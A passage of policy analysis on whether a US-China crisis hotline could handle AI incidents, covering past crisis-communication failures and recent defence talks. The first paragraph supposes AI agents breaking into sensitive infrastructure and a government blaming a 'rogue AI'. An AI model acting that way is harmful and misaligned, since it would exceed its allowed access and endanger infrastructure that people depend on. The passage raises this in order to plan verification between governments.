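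The warning would also need some proof. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A guilty government could use the channel to blame a "rogue AI", so it would help if the two sides agreed in advance on which records an honest government should share.

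Previous crises suggest that leaders may not use a channel when they are angry. After the Belgrade bombing, the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, did not take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Military contacts have improved since then. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, although a separate memorandum on preventing accidents has made slow progress.

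Even a channel that worked perfectly would connect only governments. A private message from Beijing might give an American president a good reason to wait, but voters who had already seen convincing evidence against China would not know about it unless the two governments agreed to publish what they had learned.
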